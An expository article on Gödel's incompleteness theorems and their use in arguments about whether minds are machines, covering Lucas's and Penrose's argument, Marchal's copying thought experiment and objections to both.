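# Gödel's incompleteness theorems and first-person indeterminacy in arguments about machine consciousness

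## Machines, minds and the two arguments

Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems (1931) are two results in mathematical logic about the limits of what a fixed set of axioms and rules can prove. The philosopher J. R. Lucas used them in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961) to argue that the human mind is not a machine, and the physicist Roger Penrose later revived the argument in two books. The arguments that descend from their work are together called the Lucas-Penrose argument.

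First-person indeterminacy comes from a different argument, in which Bruno Marchal, of the Université de Bruxelles, assumes that we are machines and asks what would follow. He argues that, if so, a person about to enter a copying device cannot predict which copy's experience will be theirs, even though an outside observer can predict everything the device will do. He coined the name "1-indeterminacy" for this. Most readers start with the version of the argument in *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations* (Marchal, 2004).

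Both lines of thought depend on an exact idea of what a machine is.

### Turing machines and formal systems

That idea comes from the mathematician Alan Turing. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) compared a person working out a number to a machine that can be in only finitely many conditions. The machine has a tape, the counterpart of the person's paper, divided into squares that are either blank or hold one symbol. It scans one square at a time. Its condition and the symbol on that square determine what it does next. It may print a symbol, erase one, move one square left or right, and pass into another condition. A table of these rules completely describes the machine. Turing's first example needs four conditions to print 0 and 1 alternately forever, with a blank square after each figure.

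| Condition | Scanned square | Action | Next condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blank | print 0, move right | 2 |
| 2 | blank | move right | 3 |
| 3 | blank | print 1, move right | 4 |
| 4 | blank | move right | 1 |

Turing then showed how to turn any such table into a whole number. In his code the top row becomes 313325311, where 31 stands for condition 1, 3 for a blank square, 32 for the figure 0, 5 for a move to the right and 311 for condition 2. The whole machine becomes a 47-digit number. Machines can work on numbers, so one machine can take the description of another as its data. Turing designed a universal machine that reads the description of any computing machine from the start of its tape and computes the same sequence of figures. Lucas relies on the fact that a machine has a finite specification that somebody else could inspect, and Marchal on the fact that a machine's state is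 data, which a technician could store, send abroad or copy twice.

A formal system is a set of axioms together with rules for deriving statements from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that both parts must be mechanical, meaning that there is a procedure for deciding whether a given statement is an axiom and another for deciding whether a given step follows a rule. A procedure can then check whether any finite sequence of formulas is a proof. The last line of a proof is a theorem. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, which has a few axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, and the principle of induction, which says that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. Induction supplies infinitely many axioms, one for each property that the language can express, but a program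 can still recognise each of them. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

Formal systems and Turing machines correspond, and one direction is easy to show. A machine can run through all finite sequences of formulas, shortest first, check whether each is a proof, and print the last line of every sequence that passes. It will eventually print every theorem of the system. This does not necessarily give a way to identify the statements that are not theorems, because a statement that has not yet been printed may still be printed later.

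For the other direction, take a machine that prints statements of arithmetic. Lucas pointed out that it has finitely many starting assumptions and types of operation, so with enough time and patience one could write out its workings in symbols. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* reports his reasoning that the written version would be a formal proof, and that the machine's output would correspond to the theorems of a formal system. Lucas even called a machine "a concrete instantiation of a formal system". This slightly overstates the case, because a machine prints marks, and there is no formal system until someone specifies which marks count as which statements. They can then treat the printed statements as axioms, add the ordinary rules of logic, and obtain a system whose theorems a program can list.

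The correspondence also matters for the history of Gödel's result. His 1931 proof dealt with a variant of the system in Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica* and with certain extensions of it. Nobody could yet state the theorem for formal systems in general, because there was no exact account of "mechanical". Gödel credited Turing's work with making the general statement possible.

### The Church-Turing thesis

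Logicians call a method effective if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, reaches its result in finitely many steps, needs no equipment beyond paper and pencil, and requires no insight or ingenuity. Long division is an example. The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can compute any function whose values a person can work out by an effective method. It is also named after Alonzo Church because he independently proposed an equivalent thesis in the same year as Turing, using quite different mathematics.

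The evidence for the Church-Turing thesis is good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, every effectively calculable function that anyone has investigated has turned out to be computable by a Turing machine, and every attempt to define effective calculation exactly has picked out the same class of functions. Turing also argued from the limits of a human calculator, who can distinguish only finitely many symbols, take in only a limited number of squares of paper at a glance, and have only finitely many relevant states of mind. He did not regard this as a mathematical proof, because he thought any argument for the thesis must ultimately rest on intuition. The philosopher Saul Kripke later argued that a proof is possible.

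The Church-Turing thesis concerns what people can do by rote. Philosophers of mind have often overstated it, but it does not imply that a Turing machine can do whatever any machine can do, let alone whatever a brain can do. Logicians have described an imaginary accelerating machine that takes one unit of time for its first step and half as long for each step as for the one before, so it completes infinitely many steps in two units. Such a machine could determine, for any Turing machine, whether it ever stops, which no Turing machine can do in every case. The thesis has no bearing on whether physics allows anything of this kind.

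One can accept the Church-Turing thesis and still deny that the mind is a machine, as Gödel did. He called Turing's analysis of computability "correct … beyond any doubt", but he believed that the human mind surpasses every finite machine. Marchal, on the other side of the debate, assumes a version of Church's thesis in which all universal digital machines compute the same functions and can simulate one another exactly. He still needs a further assumption to connect those machines with people.

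### Two theses called mechanism

Mechanism is the thesis that the mind is a machine, meaning that a Turing machine could implement it. Writers use the word for two rather different claims.

In one sense, mechanism is the claim that some Turing machine could produce all the mathematics that an idealised mind can. An idealised mind is a human mathematician imagined without limits of time, memory or attention. The idealisation is hard to avoid because any actual mathematician writes down only finitely many statements, and a machine can store any finite list, so the claim is trivially true of actual mathematicians. Lucas attacks mechanism in this sense, and his argument does not involve what, if anything, the machine feels.

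The other claim is that a machine could have experiences as we do. Computationalism is a strong and definite version of this claim. It holds that a person would survive, and notice no difference, if a correct digital copy replaced their brain. Marchal calls this the "yes doctor" hypothesis, after the patient who agrees to the operation. A copy must be made at some level of detail, perhaps that of nerve cells, molecules or something finer. The substitution level is the level at which the patient would come through unchanged. Marchal assumes only that such a level exists. He argues that nobody could ever know which it is, and he allows that the thing to be copied might extend far beyond the skull. His own version, "comp", combines the yes-doctor hypothesis with Church's thesis and arithmetical realism, the view that statements about numbers are true or false independently of us and of the physical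 world.

The two claims are connected but not equivalent. A machine might print every theorem an idealised mathematician could prove and still experience nothing. But computationalism implies that a correctly functioning digital copy of a person would write the same proofs as the original in the same circumstances. If a person had mathematical powers beyond every Turing machine, no digital copy of that person could be correct. Marchal's starting assumption is therefore false if Lucas is right and his claim about the idealised mind also holds for actual people. Refuting Lucas would not show that the assumption is true.

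### First-person and third-person descriptions

Suppose a patient goes under general anaesthetic at nine in the morning and wakes at noon. In her diary she might write that she counted backwards from ten, got as far as seven, and was then lying in a different room with a sore throat. The nurse, who was present throughout, records three hours of surgery between the counting and the sore throat. Both accounts are correct. The diary is a first-person description of the morning, and the nurse's notes are a third-person description.

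Marchal defines his terms this way, by the contents of diaries. A third-person description is what an outside observer of an experiment would record, even if the observer uses the word "I". A first-person description is what the subject would record in a diary carried through the experiment, so if a device takes the subject apart and rebuilds them elsewhere, it does the same to the diary. The definition doesn't depend on most theories of consciousness, because it covers only what the subject would be in a position to write down. Such a thin definition is useful at the outset because people who disagree about what experience is can usually agree about what would be in the diary.

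### The two arguments

Lucas and Penrose reason from what machines cannot prove. By Gödel's theorem, for any consistent machine that can do simple arithmetic, there is a sentence of arithmetic that it can never produce as true. Lucas claims that we can nevertheless see that the sentence is true, and concludes that no machine is an adequate model of the mind. Penrose also concludes that consciousness arises from quantum processes in the brain and that we will need new physics to understand it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a wide consensus that the argument from Gödel's theorem fails, usually on the ground that we can see the truth of the sentence only if we can first see that the machine is consistent.

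Marchal takes mechanism, in the sense that concerns experience, as a working hypothesis, without defending or attacking it. If a person is a machine, a device could scan them in one city and rebuild them in two others. Even if an observer described the whole procedure beforehand, the person could not say which city they would later find named in their diary. From this he argues that physics must be derivable from facts about computation.

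People often conflate these two arguments, which is understandable because Gödel's name and the word "mechanism" come up in both. In both, a complete specification of a machine also seems to leave something out, which is the truth of a sentence for Lucas and the answer to a question about one's own future for Marchal. But Lucas treats the gap as proof that we are not machines, whereas Marchal derives his gap from the assumption that we are, so it can hardly count against that assumption. The copying argument does not use incompleteness. Marchal brings in Gödel's theorems later, to support mechanism. He writes that no logician he knows of has found Lucas or Penrose convincing, and he agrees with the philosopher Judson Webb that incompleteness was good news for the mechanist.

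### Chronology

Gödel announced his first theorem at a conference in Königsberg in September 1930 and published both theorems in January 1931. Turing's paper on computable numbers followed in 1936. By the late 1940s Turing was responding to the argument from Gödel's theorem against mechanism. Gödel was more guarded in a 1951 lecture, where he held that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or there are problems about whole-number equations that nobody could ever solve. The lecture was not published until 1995, so the debate Lucas opened in 1961 went on for decades without it. Penrose published *The Emperor's New Mind* in 1989 and *Shadows of the Mind*, with a new form of the argument, in 1994.

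Marchal's work overlaps with Penrose's in time but owes little to it. By his own account, Marchal argued in 1988 that experience cannot be tied to the physical activity of a particular machine. The philosopher Tim Maudlin reached the same result independently in 1989. In January 2000 Marchal posted a fifteen-step version, *UDA (Universal Dovetailer Argument)*, to an internet discussion list (Marchal 2000). In it he wrote of "1-indeterminateness" and "1-indeterminism", and argued that they follow from the determinism of the outside description. In the 2004 paper he reduced the fifteen steps to eight and settled on the term "1-indeterminacy".

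## What Gödel's theorems prove

Much of the argument over Lucas depends on what Gödel's two theorems assume. A formal system is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in its modern form, is that no consistent formal system containing a modest amount of arithmetic is complete. The second theorem is that no such system proves its own consistency.

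The modest amount of arithmetic that the first theorem requires is Robinson arithmetic, usually written Q. Its seven axioms say that zero is not the successor of any number, that different numbers have different successors, that every number except zero is the successor of some number, and, in the other four, how to add and multiply. Q has no induction principle. A system qualifies if it contains Q or if Q can be translated into it, so the theorem also covers set theory. The usual proofs of the second theorem need a little more, roughly Q with induction for simple formulas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two examples of theories that the theorems do not cover. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is complete, and Alfred Tarski proved that the standard theory of Euclidean geometry is complete too. Neither can express enough about whole numbers for Gödel's construction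 to work.

From here on, F is any formal system that contains enough arithmetic.

### Coding sentences and proofs as numbers

Gödel's construction begins by turning the sentences of F into numbers. Suppose the symbol 0 gets the number 1, the successor mark gets 2 and the equals sign gets 3. The code for a formula is the product of successive primes, each raised to the number of the corresponding symbol. The formula 0 = 0 becomes 2¹ × 3³ × 5¹, which is 270. Every whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so anyone who knows the symbols' numbers can recover the formula from 270. Applying the same method to the numbers of the formulas in a proof turns the whole proof into a single number. Many other codes would work equally well, as long as a program can convert in both directions.

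Facts about formulas now correspond to facts about numbers. In this code, a formula begins with the symbol 0 exactly when its number is even but not divisible by 4. The relation "m is the number of a proof of the formula with number n" is far more complicated, but a program can check it, because a program can check proofs. The language of arithmetic can express any relation that a program can check, so it can express this one with a formula, Prf(x, y). For any numbers m and n, F proves Prf(m, n) if m is the number of a proof of the formula with number n, and proves the negation if it isn't.

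The provability formula is "there is an x such that Prf(x, y)". For any sentence A, □A is this formula with A's number in place of y. It is a statement about whole numbers, and it is true exactly when F proves A.

If F proves A, some number codes the proof, and F can verify that it does, so F also proves □A. However, F's failure to prove A does not guarantee that F proves ¬□A. F can prove of each number separately that it does not code a proof of A, but these infinitely many proofs do not combine into a single proof that no number does.

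### The diagonal lemma

The diagonal lemma is a general method for constructing sentences that refer to their own code numbers. For any formula A(x) that expresses a property of a number x, one can mechanically construct a sentence D, with code number d, such that F proves "D if and only if A(d)". Gödel proved only the case he needed, where the property concerns provability. Rudolf Carnap seems to have been the first to find the general version, in 1934.

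A sentence can refer to its own number by containing a description that picks out that number. It can't contain the number itself, because in the usual codes a sentence's number is much too large to fit in the sentence.

Take the property of being even. Let sub(m, n) be the number of the sentence you get by taking the formula with number m and writing the numeral for n in place of its variable. This operation is purely mechanical, so arithmetic can express it. Now consider the formula

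sub(x, x) is even.

This formula has a code number. The real one would be enormous, so pretend that it is 500. Writing 500 in place of x gives a sentence, which we can call D:

sub(500, 500) is even.

By definition, sub(500, 500) is the number of the formula we get by writing 500 in place of x in formula number 500. Formula number 500 is "sub(x, x) is even", so the substitution gives "sub(500, 500) is even", which is D. So sub(500, 500) is D's own number, and D is true exactly when that number is even. The 500 that appears in D is the number of the formula D came from.

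The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* gives the general proof in full, with an arbitrary formula A in place of "is even". Arithmetic has no symbol "sub", so the starting formula has to be "there is a y such that A(y), and y is the result of substituting x into formula number x". When x is 500, F can prove that exactly one y is the result of this substitution, and from this it can prove that D holds if and only if A(d) does.

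### The Gödel sentence and the first theorem

Now apply the lemma to the property of not being provable in F. It yields a sentence G, the Gödel sentence of F, such that F proves

G if and only if not □G.

Suppose F proved G. It would then also prove □G, because F proves □A whenever it proves A. But the equivalence would let it prove "not □G" too, which would make F inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G.

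Consistency does not guarantee that F also fails to prove the negation of G. Suppose F is consistent and proves "not G". By the equivalence, it also proves □G, the claim that some number codes a proof of G. But since F is consistent, it has no proof of G, so for each of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, F proves that the number does not code a proof of G. This does not make F inconsistent, because F never proves both a statement and its negation.

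Gödel excluded this case with an extra assumption he called ω-consistency. A weaker assumption, 1-consistency, is enough. It amounts to requiring that F prove no false statement of the form "there is a number with property p", where p is a property that a program can check for any given number. Every sound system meets this requirement, but some consistent systems do not.

In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption by using a different sentence. Rosser's sentence, R, is equivalent in F to the statement that for every proof of R there is a proof of "not R" with a smaller code number. Suppose that F is consistent. If F proves R by a proof with number p, then no number below p codes a proof of "not R", and F can prove this because there are only finitely many cases to check. F can therefore prove "not R" as well, which contradicts its consistency. If instead F proves "not R" by a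 proof with number q, then F can prove that no number up to q codes a proof of R. Any proof of R would therefore have a number larger than q, and the proof of "not R" numbered q would be the smaller one that R requires. So F can prove R, which again contradicts its consistency. A consistent F therefore proves neither R nor its negation.

If F is consistent, G is also true, because G is equivalent to the statement that no number codes a proof of G, and in a consistent F no number does. This is why G is often called "true but unprovable", and why Lucas claims that a human being can see the truth of something the machine cannot prove. But the theorem shows only that G is true if F is consistent, and it doesn't help us find out whether F is consistent.

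If F is consistent, it cannot prove G, but other systems can. Adding G to F as a new axiom gives a system that proves G in one line. This larger system has its own Gödel sentence, which it cannot prove if it is consistent. The same is true after every further addition, as long as a program can still recognise the axioms.

### The second theorem

An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including 0 = 1. The arithmetical sentence "not □(0 = 1)", usually written Con(F), therefore expresses the consistency of F.

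The argument that a consistent F does not prove G is short and elementary, so it should be possible to formalize it within F. Detlefsen (1998) describes this formalization as the essential part of the proof of the second theorem in *Gödel's theorems*. It requires □ to have three properties, known as the derivability conditions. The arrow in these conditions means "if … then".

- D1: if F proves A, then F proves □A.
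- D2: F proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- D3: F proves □A → □□A.

D1 is the rule from the last section. D2 holds because joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A gives a proof of B, and F can prove this. D3 is the hardest to establish because F itself must prove every instance of D1. *A note on derivability conditions* (2019) credits D1 and D2 to David Hilbert and Paul Bernays and D3 to Martin Löb. Some books swap the numbering of D2 and D3.

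Given these conditions, F proves each of the following lines.

1. G → (□G → 0 = 1). This is half of the equivalence for G, because "not □G" amounts to "□G → 0 = 1".
2. □G → (□□G → □(0 = 1)). Apply D1 to line 1, and then D2 twice.
3. □G → □□G. This is D3.
4. □G → □(0 = 1). This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. Con(F) → not □G. This is line 4 turned round.
6. Con(F) → G. This follows from line 5 and the equivalence for G.

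So F proves that if F is consistent, then its Gödel sentence G is true. If F also proved Con(F), the statement that F is consistent, it would prove G. But no consistent system proves its own Gödel sentence, so a consistent F does not prove Con(F).

F also proves the converse, G → Con(F), because one can derive anything from 0 = 1, including G. G and Con(F) are therefore equivalent given the ordinary arithmetic in F, and anyone who has established one can establish the other with a few more lines of logic.

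John von Neumann heard Gödel announce the first theorem in 1930, worked out the second independently, and wrote to him about it that November. Gödel's paper only outlined the proof of the second theorem. According to *Some abstract versions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem based on non-classical logics* (2016), he never published the full version he had promised, and the first detailed proof appeared in Hilbert and Bernays's monograph.

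The second theorem is more delicate than the first because it depends on how one writes the statement of consistency. If F is consistent, exactly the same sentences have proofs in Rosser's sense (proofs with no smaller-numbered proof of the negation) as in the ordinary sense. But F can easily prove that 0 = 1 has no proof in Rosser's sense. The theorem therefore applies to statements of consistency built from a provability formula that meets conditions such as D1 to D3, and philosophers still discuss which formulas really express consistency.

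The theorem also leaves open whether people can establish F's consistency by other means. In 1936, Gerhard Gentzen proved that Peano arithmetic is consistent, using a form of induction that extends beyond the whole numbers and that Peano arithmetic cannot justify. A proof of Con(F) within F would have been poor evidence that F is consistent, since an inconsistent system can also prove its own consistency.

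A system can be consistent but not sound, meaning that it proves some false statements. Let F′ be Peano arithmetic together with the new axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". If Peano arithmetic is consistent, so is F′, because Peano arithmetic cannot refute the new axiom. But since F′ contains Peano arithmetic, it proves its own inconsistency. That is, it proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1, although no number does. By the equivalence above, F′ therefore also proves the negation of its own Gödel sentence, even though that sentence is true.

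The table lists what each result requires of F.

| Result | Arithmetic needed | Further condition on F |
|---|---|---|
| F does not prove G | Q | consistency |
| F does not prove "not G" | Q | 1-consistency |
| F proves neither R nor "not R" | Q | consistency |
| F does not prove Con(F) | Q with some induction | consistency |
| F does not prove "not Con(F)" | Q with some induction | 1-consistency |

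### Löb's theorem

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin considered the opposite of a Gödel sentence, a sentence H for which F proves "H if and only if □H", so that H is true exactly when it is provable. He asked whether F proves H. The answer isn't obvious, because H could consistently be either true and provable or false and unprovable.

Löb answered the question in 1955 with a more general result. Löb's theorem is that if F proves □P → P, then F proves P. The proof in *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023) uses the diagonal lemma to construct a sentence L such that F proves "L if and only if (□L → P)". Suppose F proves □P → P. Then F also proves each of these.

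1. L → (□L → P). This is half of the equivalence for L.
2. □L → (□□L → □P). Apply D1 to line 1, and then D2 twice.
3. □L → □P. Use D3 to supply □□L.
4. □L → P. Combine line 3 with the assumption □P → P.
5. L. By the equivalence, L is just what line 4 states.
6. □L. Apply D1 to line 5.
7. P. This follows from lines 4 and 6.

Henkin's sentence H is therefore provable, since F proves □H → H by assumption.

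The second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem where P is 0 = 1. Con(F) amounts to □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. If F proved Con(F), then by Löb's theorem it would prove 0 = 1 and be inconsistent. *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) derives the second theorem this way in a single sentence. L becomes the Gödel sentence when P is 0 = 1, which is why the two derivations look so similar.

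The theorem strictly limits what a system can prove about its own soundness. The formula □P → P means that if F proves P, then P is true. Even if F is sound, it can prove this formula only for sentences P that it already proves. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Peano arithmetic cannot prove "if Peano arithmetic proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" unless it can prove the conjecture itself.

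### Tarski's theorem

The soundness of F is the claim that everything F proves is true. F cannot express this claim as a single sentence because, by Tarski's theorem, it has no formula for "is true".

If F is consistent, it has no formula True(x) such that, for every sentence A with number a, F proves "True(a) if and only if A". If there were one, applying the diagonal lemma to "not True(x)" would yield a sentence S, with number s, such that F proves "S if and only if not True(s)". But F would also prove "True(s) if and only if S", so it would be inconsistent. A similar argument shows that no formula of arithmetic is true of exactly the code numbers of the true arithmetical sentences. This is the reasoning of the ancient liar paradox, in which a speaker says that what he is now saying is false. For provability, the same construction gives an unprovable sentence but no paradox, because arithmetic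 has a formula for provability and a sentence can be true without being provable.

In 1930, before he found the incompleteness theorems, Gödel was trying to prove the consistency of the theory of real numbers within arithmetic, and he noticed that he needed a definition of arithmetical truth that arithmetic could not supply. This implies a simple form of incompleteness. Arithmetic can define which sentences F proves but not which sentences are true, so the provable sentences and the true ones cannot be the same. If F is sound, some truths must therefore be unprovable in F. The argument doesn't produce an example of such a truth, and it depends on the concept of truth, which some of the philosophers around Gödel in Vienna regarded as suspect or even meaningless. He therefore rebuilt the proof using only notions such as consistency, which can be defined in terms of symbols alone.

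### Programs that always halt

Incompleteness also has a version about computer programs, used in Marchal's 2004 paper, that needs neither code numbers for formulas nor a provability formula. It concerns programs that take a whole number as input and are supposed to return a whole number. Some return an answer for every input, while others run forever on some inputs. No program can list exactly the programs that always halt.

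Suppose one could, and call the programs on its list P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. Define a function g by

g(n) = Pₙ(n) + 1.

The procedure for computing g(n) runs the listing program until it produces its nth program, runs that program on n, and adds 1. If the first three programs returned n, n² and 7, g would begin 2, 5, 8. Every program on the list always halts, so this procedure always halts too. It should therefore be on the list, as Pₖ for some k. But then Pₖ(k) = g(k) = Pₖ(k) + 1, which is impossible.

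A list of all programs, including those that sometimes fail to halt, raises no such problem and is easy to produce. Some program Pₖ on the list follows the recipe for g. Running Pₖ on k requires running Pₖ on k again and adding 1 to the result, so it never halts. There is no contradiction, because g(k) has no value.

To derive incompleteness, let F be a sound system that can express "program e halts on every input". We can list the theorems of F that have this form. Because F is sound, every program they name does halt on every input. The list of programs they name cannot include all programs that always halt, so there is a program that always halts although F cannot prove that it does. One example is the program that computes g from this list. This argument assumes more than Rosser's does, because it requires F to be sound, at least about halting.

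*Incompleteness Ex Machina* (2019) derives the first theorem from the halting problem instead. Suppose a program H could decide, for every program A, whether A halts when run on its own source code. Then we could write a program that halts on A if H answers "no" and loops forever if H answers "yes". This program would halt on its own source code exactly when it does not, so H cannot exist. But if a sound F could settle every question of this kind, H could find each answer by searching through F's proofs. Therefore, some program runs forever on its own source code, but F cannot prove that it does.

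### Machine-checked proofs

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Shankar used one in 1986 to check the first incompleteness theorem for a theory of finite sets. In *Essential Incompleteness of Arithmetic Verified by Coq*, O'Connor (2005) used the proof assistant Coq to check Rosser's form of the theorem for arithmetic.

The second theorem took longer to check by machine, because its proof requires establishing condition D3 in detail. Paulson (2014), in *A Machine-Assisted Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, reports what was apparently the first such check, using the proof assistant Isabelle and again a theory of finite sets. Proving that substitution gives a unique result, which a textbook can pass over in a line, took about 600 lines of explicit reasoning inside the theory. Nobody doubted the theorem, but few people had ever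 seen a complete proof of it. Paulson found that two standard accounts of a crucial step were misleading, and that the published proof he was following had a significant gap, which he closed by a different method.

Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, describe proofs of both theorems in the proof assistant Lean. As far as they know, their proofs are the first to stay entirely within arithmetic. They also checked Rosser's version, Löb's theorem and Tarski's theorem. To apply the results to Peano arithmetic, they also proved in Lean that Peano arithmetic is 1-consistent, and therefore consistent. This doesn't conflict with the second theorem, because Lean's logic is stronger than Peano arithmetic. With these results, a computer has checked a proof that Peano arithmetic cannot prove every arithmetical truth.

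A further result concerns the length of proofs. It uses a sentence equivalent to "there is no proof of this sentence with a code number below N", rather than one equivalent to its own unprovability. If F is sound, the sentence is true, and F can prove it by checking the finitely many numbers below N. But every proof of it has a code number of at least N. Saitou and Noguchi choose N from a function whose value is 16 at 2 and 2²⁵⁶ at 3, so for larger inputs no human could write the proof down or even read it. A sentence that a system can prove "in principle" can therefore be as far beyond actual mathematicians as one it cannot prove.

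### What self-reference means here

Popular accounts often paraphrase the Gödel sentence G as "I am not provable". The paraphrase is a useful guide to the proof, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against taking it literally. F proves that G and a certain statement about G's code number are either both true or both false. This does not give them the same meaning, just as "2 + 2 = 4" and "7 is prime" are both true but are about different things.

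In the language of F, G is a statement about adding and multiplying whole numbers. Later work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, Julia Robinson and Yuri Matiyasevich lets us restate G as the claim that a particular polynomial equation has no whole-number solutions. Someone who saw the equation without knowing the code would have no reason to read that claim as being about proofs or about itself. It can be read that way only under a coding scheme that people chose, just as 270 stands for 0 = 0 only under the table given earlier.

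Self-reference in this sense does not imply awareness. The diagonal lemma works for any property that arithmetic can express, and "sub(500, 500) is even" refers to itself in the same way as G. A clerk could produce either sentence by following the rules for substitution, without understanding its purpose. Even a weak system can have a Gödel sentence. Robinson arithmetic has one, although it cannot prove that x + y always equals y + x.

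## Lucas's argument that no machine can equal a mind

The mechanism that Lucas attacked in 1961 is a thesis about the mathematical output of an idealised mind. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, traces the use of Gödel's theorem against this thesis to the logician Emil Post, who wrote in 1941 that once somebody has made a machine, "we could prove a theorem it does not prove". Post then changed his mind and concluded only that a person cannot construct a machine that does all the thinking that person can do.

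Lucas drew the stronger conclusion and defended it for decades. His argument has six steps.

1. Every machine that produces statements of arithmetic corresponds to a formal system F, whose theorems are the statements that the machine can produce as true.
2. A machine equal to the mind can do simple arithmetic and is consistent.
3. If F is consistent and contains simple arithmetic, F does not prove its Gödel sentence G. The machine therefore cannot produce G as true.
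4. We can see that G is true.
5. So we can produce a truth that this machine cannot, and the mind is not this machine.
6. The same reasoning works against any machine that anyone names, so the mind is not a machine.

Step 3 is Gödel's first theorem, which nobody in the debate disputes. Critics have attacked all of the others.

### Machines and their output

Step 1 also covers parallel processors, neural networks and machines that make random choices. Lucas allowed a machine to choose at random, for instance by counting how many radium atoms have decayed in a container, as long as it chooses only among permitted steps. Such a machine still proves only theorems of F. Parallel processors and neural networks make some calculations faster but, as Krajewski points out, they do not enlarge the class of functions that a machine can compute in principle. Lucas conceded that a sufficiently complicated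 artefact might one day have a mind of its own, but said that it would then no longer be a machine. This could reduce the dispute to one about the word "machine", so it is better to define a machine in advance as anything equivalent to a Turing machine.

Machines that can revise their axioms are harder for Lucas's argument to handle. The logician Hartley Rogers suggested programming a machine to adopt unproved statements, such as Goldbach's conjecture, as provisional axioms, and to drop any that led to a contradiction. Lucas replied that such a machine still follows rules, so one could still construct a Gödel sentence for it.

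This reply overlooks machines that can revise what they accept. A machine could go through all the sentences of arithmetic in order, accepting each one and switching to its negation if a contradiction turns up. If its original axioms are consistent, it revises each sentence only finitely often, and the collection it finally settles on is consistent and complete. By Gödel's first theorem, no program can list that collection, so it is not a formal system and has no Gödel sentence. Putnam made the general point in 1995 that Gödel's theorem does not apply to programs that can revise their conclusions about what they have proved.

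Lucas's better reply was that the machine might settle on the negation of a Gödel sentence instead of the sentence itself. It is certain to settle on some falsehoods, because arithmetic can define the set of sentences it settles on but, by Tarski's theorem, cannot define the set of true sentences. Whether this disqualifies the machine as a model of a mathematician depends on whether mathematicians would avoid all falsehoods in the long run, which nobody has shown.

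*God, the Devil, and Gödel* (Benacerraf, 2003; first published in 1967) makes a separate objection, accusing Lucas of equivocating on the phrase "produce as true". By Gödel's theorem, neither a consistent machine nor Lucas can prove G from the machine's axioms by its rules. Lucas can only argue for G informally, and the theorem does not obviously prevent a machine from doing the same.

In *Satan stultified*, his 1968 reply to Benacerraf, Lucas (2003) argued that everything a machine does follows from its program. Even if some of its output resembled a person convincing herself of something, that output would still belong to some formal system. Krajewski makes the idea more definite by imagining a green light that comes on whenever the machine puts forward a statement as true. F then consists of every statement the machine produces while the light is on, by whatever means. This answers the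 charge of equivocation, but F is no longer a short list of axioms that a logician might survey, so it is harder to tell whether F is consistent.

### The idealised mind

Several critics objected to the comparison between a machine and an idealised mind. David Boyer argued in 1983 that a person's entire output is finite, so a machine could reproduce it after the person's death. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospective he gave as a talk in 1990, Lucas (2003) answered that the issue is whether a computer can copy "a living me", who could still do many different things. Benacerraf had already conceded that someone who proves only seventeen theorems in a lifetime may still have been capable of proving infinitely many.

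David Coder objected in 1969 that most people cannot follow Gödel's proof, so the argument shows at best that a few logicians are not machines. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lucas replied that it is merely more obvious that the logicians are not machines. Daniel Dennett objected that people do not sit around uttering theorems, but joke, make slips of the tongue and talk nonsense. Lucas said that mechanists claim to be able to explain all of that, and that a machine that reproduced a graduate's jokes but could not pass a school mathematics exam would be a poor copy of the graduate. William Hanson argued that some theorems may have proofs too long for any person to produce, and that the Gödel sentence of a machine as complicated as a mind might also be impossible for anyone to calculate. Lucas thought that other mathematicians could help.

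Lucas has the stronger case in most of these exchanges. Mechanists idealise too, since no real computer has the unlimited tape of a Turing machine. However, the idealisation does not help him with step 4. Unlimited time and paper would let a mathematician write out G for any machine, but they would not be enough for her to establish that F is consistent. By working through the proofs in F one by one, she would eventually find any contradiction. But if F is consistent, she would go on checking forever, and the checking would never entitle her to conclude that it is.

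### Knowing that F is consistent

As the proof of the second theorem shows, F itself proves that if F is consistent, then G is true. Step 4 requires us to go beyond what F proves by asserting G outright, and for that we must also know that F is consistent.

Putnam published this objection in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared. He called a similar argument in a popular book by Ernest Nagel and James Newman a "misapplication of Gödel's theorem, pure and simple". Nagel and Newman replied that he had dogmatically assumed that a machine could construct any proof of consistency that a person could. But Putnam's objection requires only that Gödel's theorem gives no reason to believe that people can establish a system's consistency in every case where they would need to.

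In a discussion at MIT in 1967, Putnam traced the mistake to a single inference. Below, "I can see that" means that I can recognise that something is true.

- I can see that, if F is consistent, G is true.
- If F is consistent, I can see that G is true.

The first statement does not imply the second. Someone who buys a lottery ticket can see that, if her number comes up, she will be rich. But her number may come up without her hearing the result, and then she can't see that she will be rich. Lucas needs the second statement about F, but Gödel's theorem supports only the first.

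Lucas knew that he needed a premise about consistency. He admits in his 1961 paper that "there is no absolute proof of this" and that we can only examine the machine to see whether it appears consistent. Logicians have found contradictions in systems that had appeared consistent.

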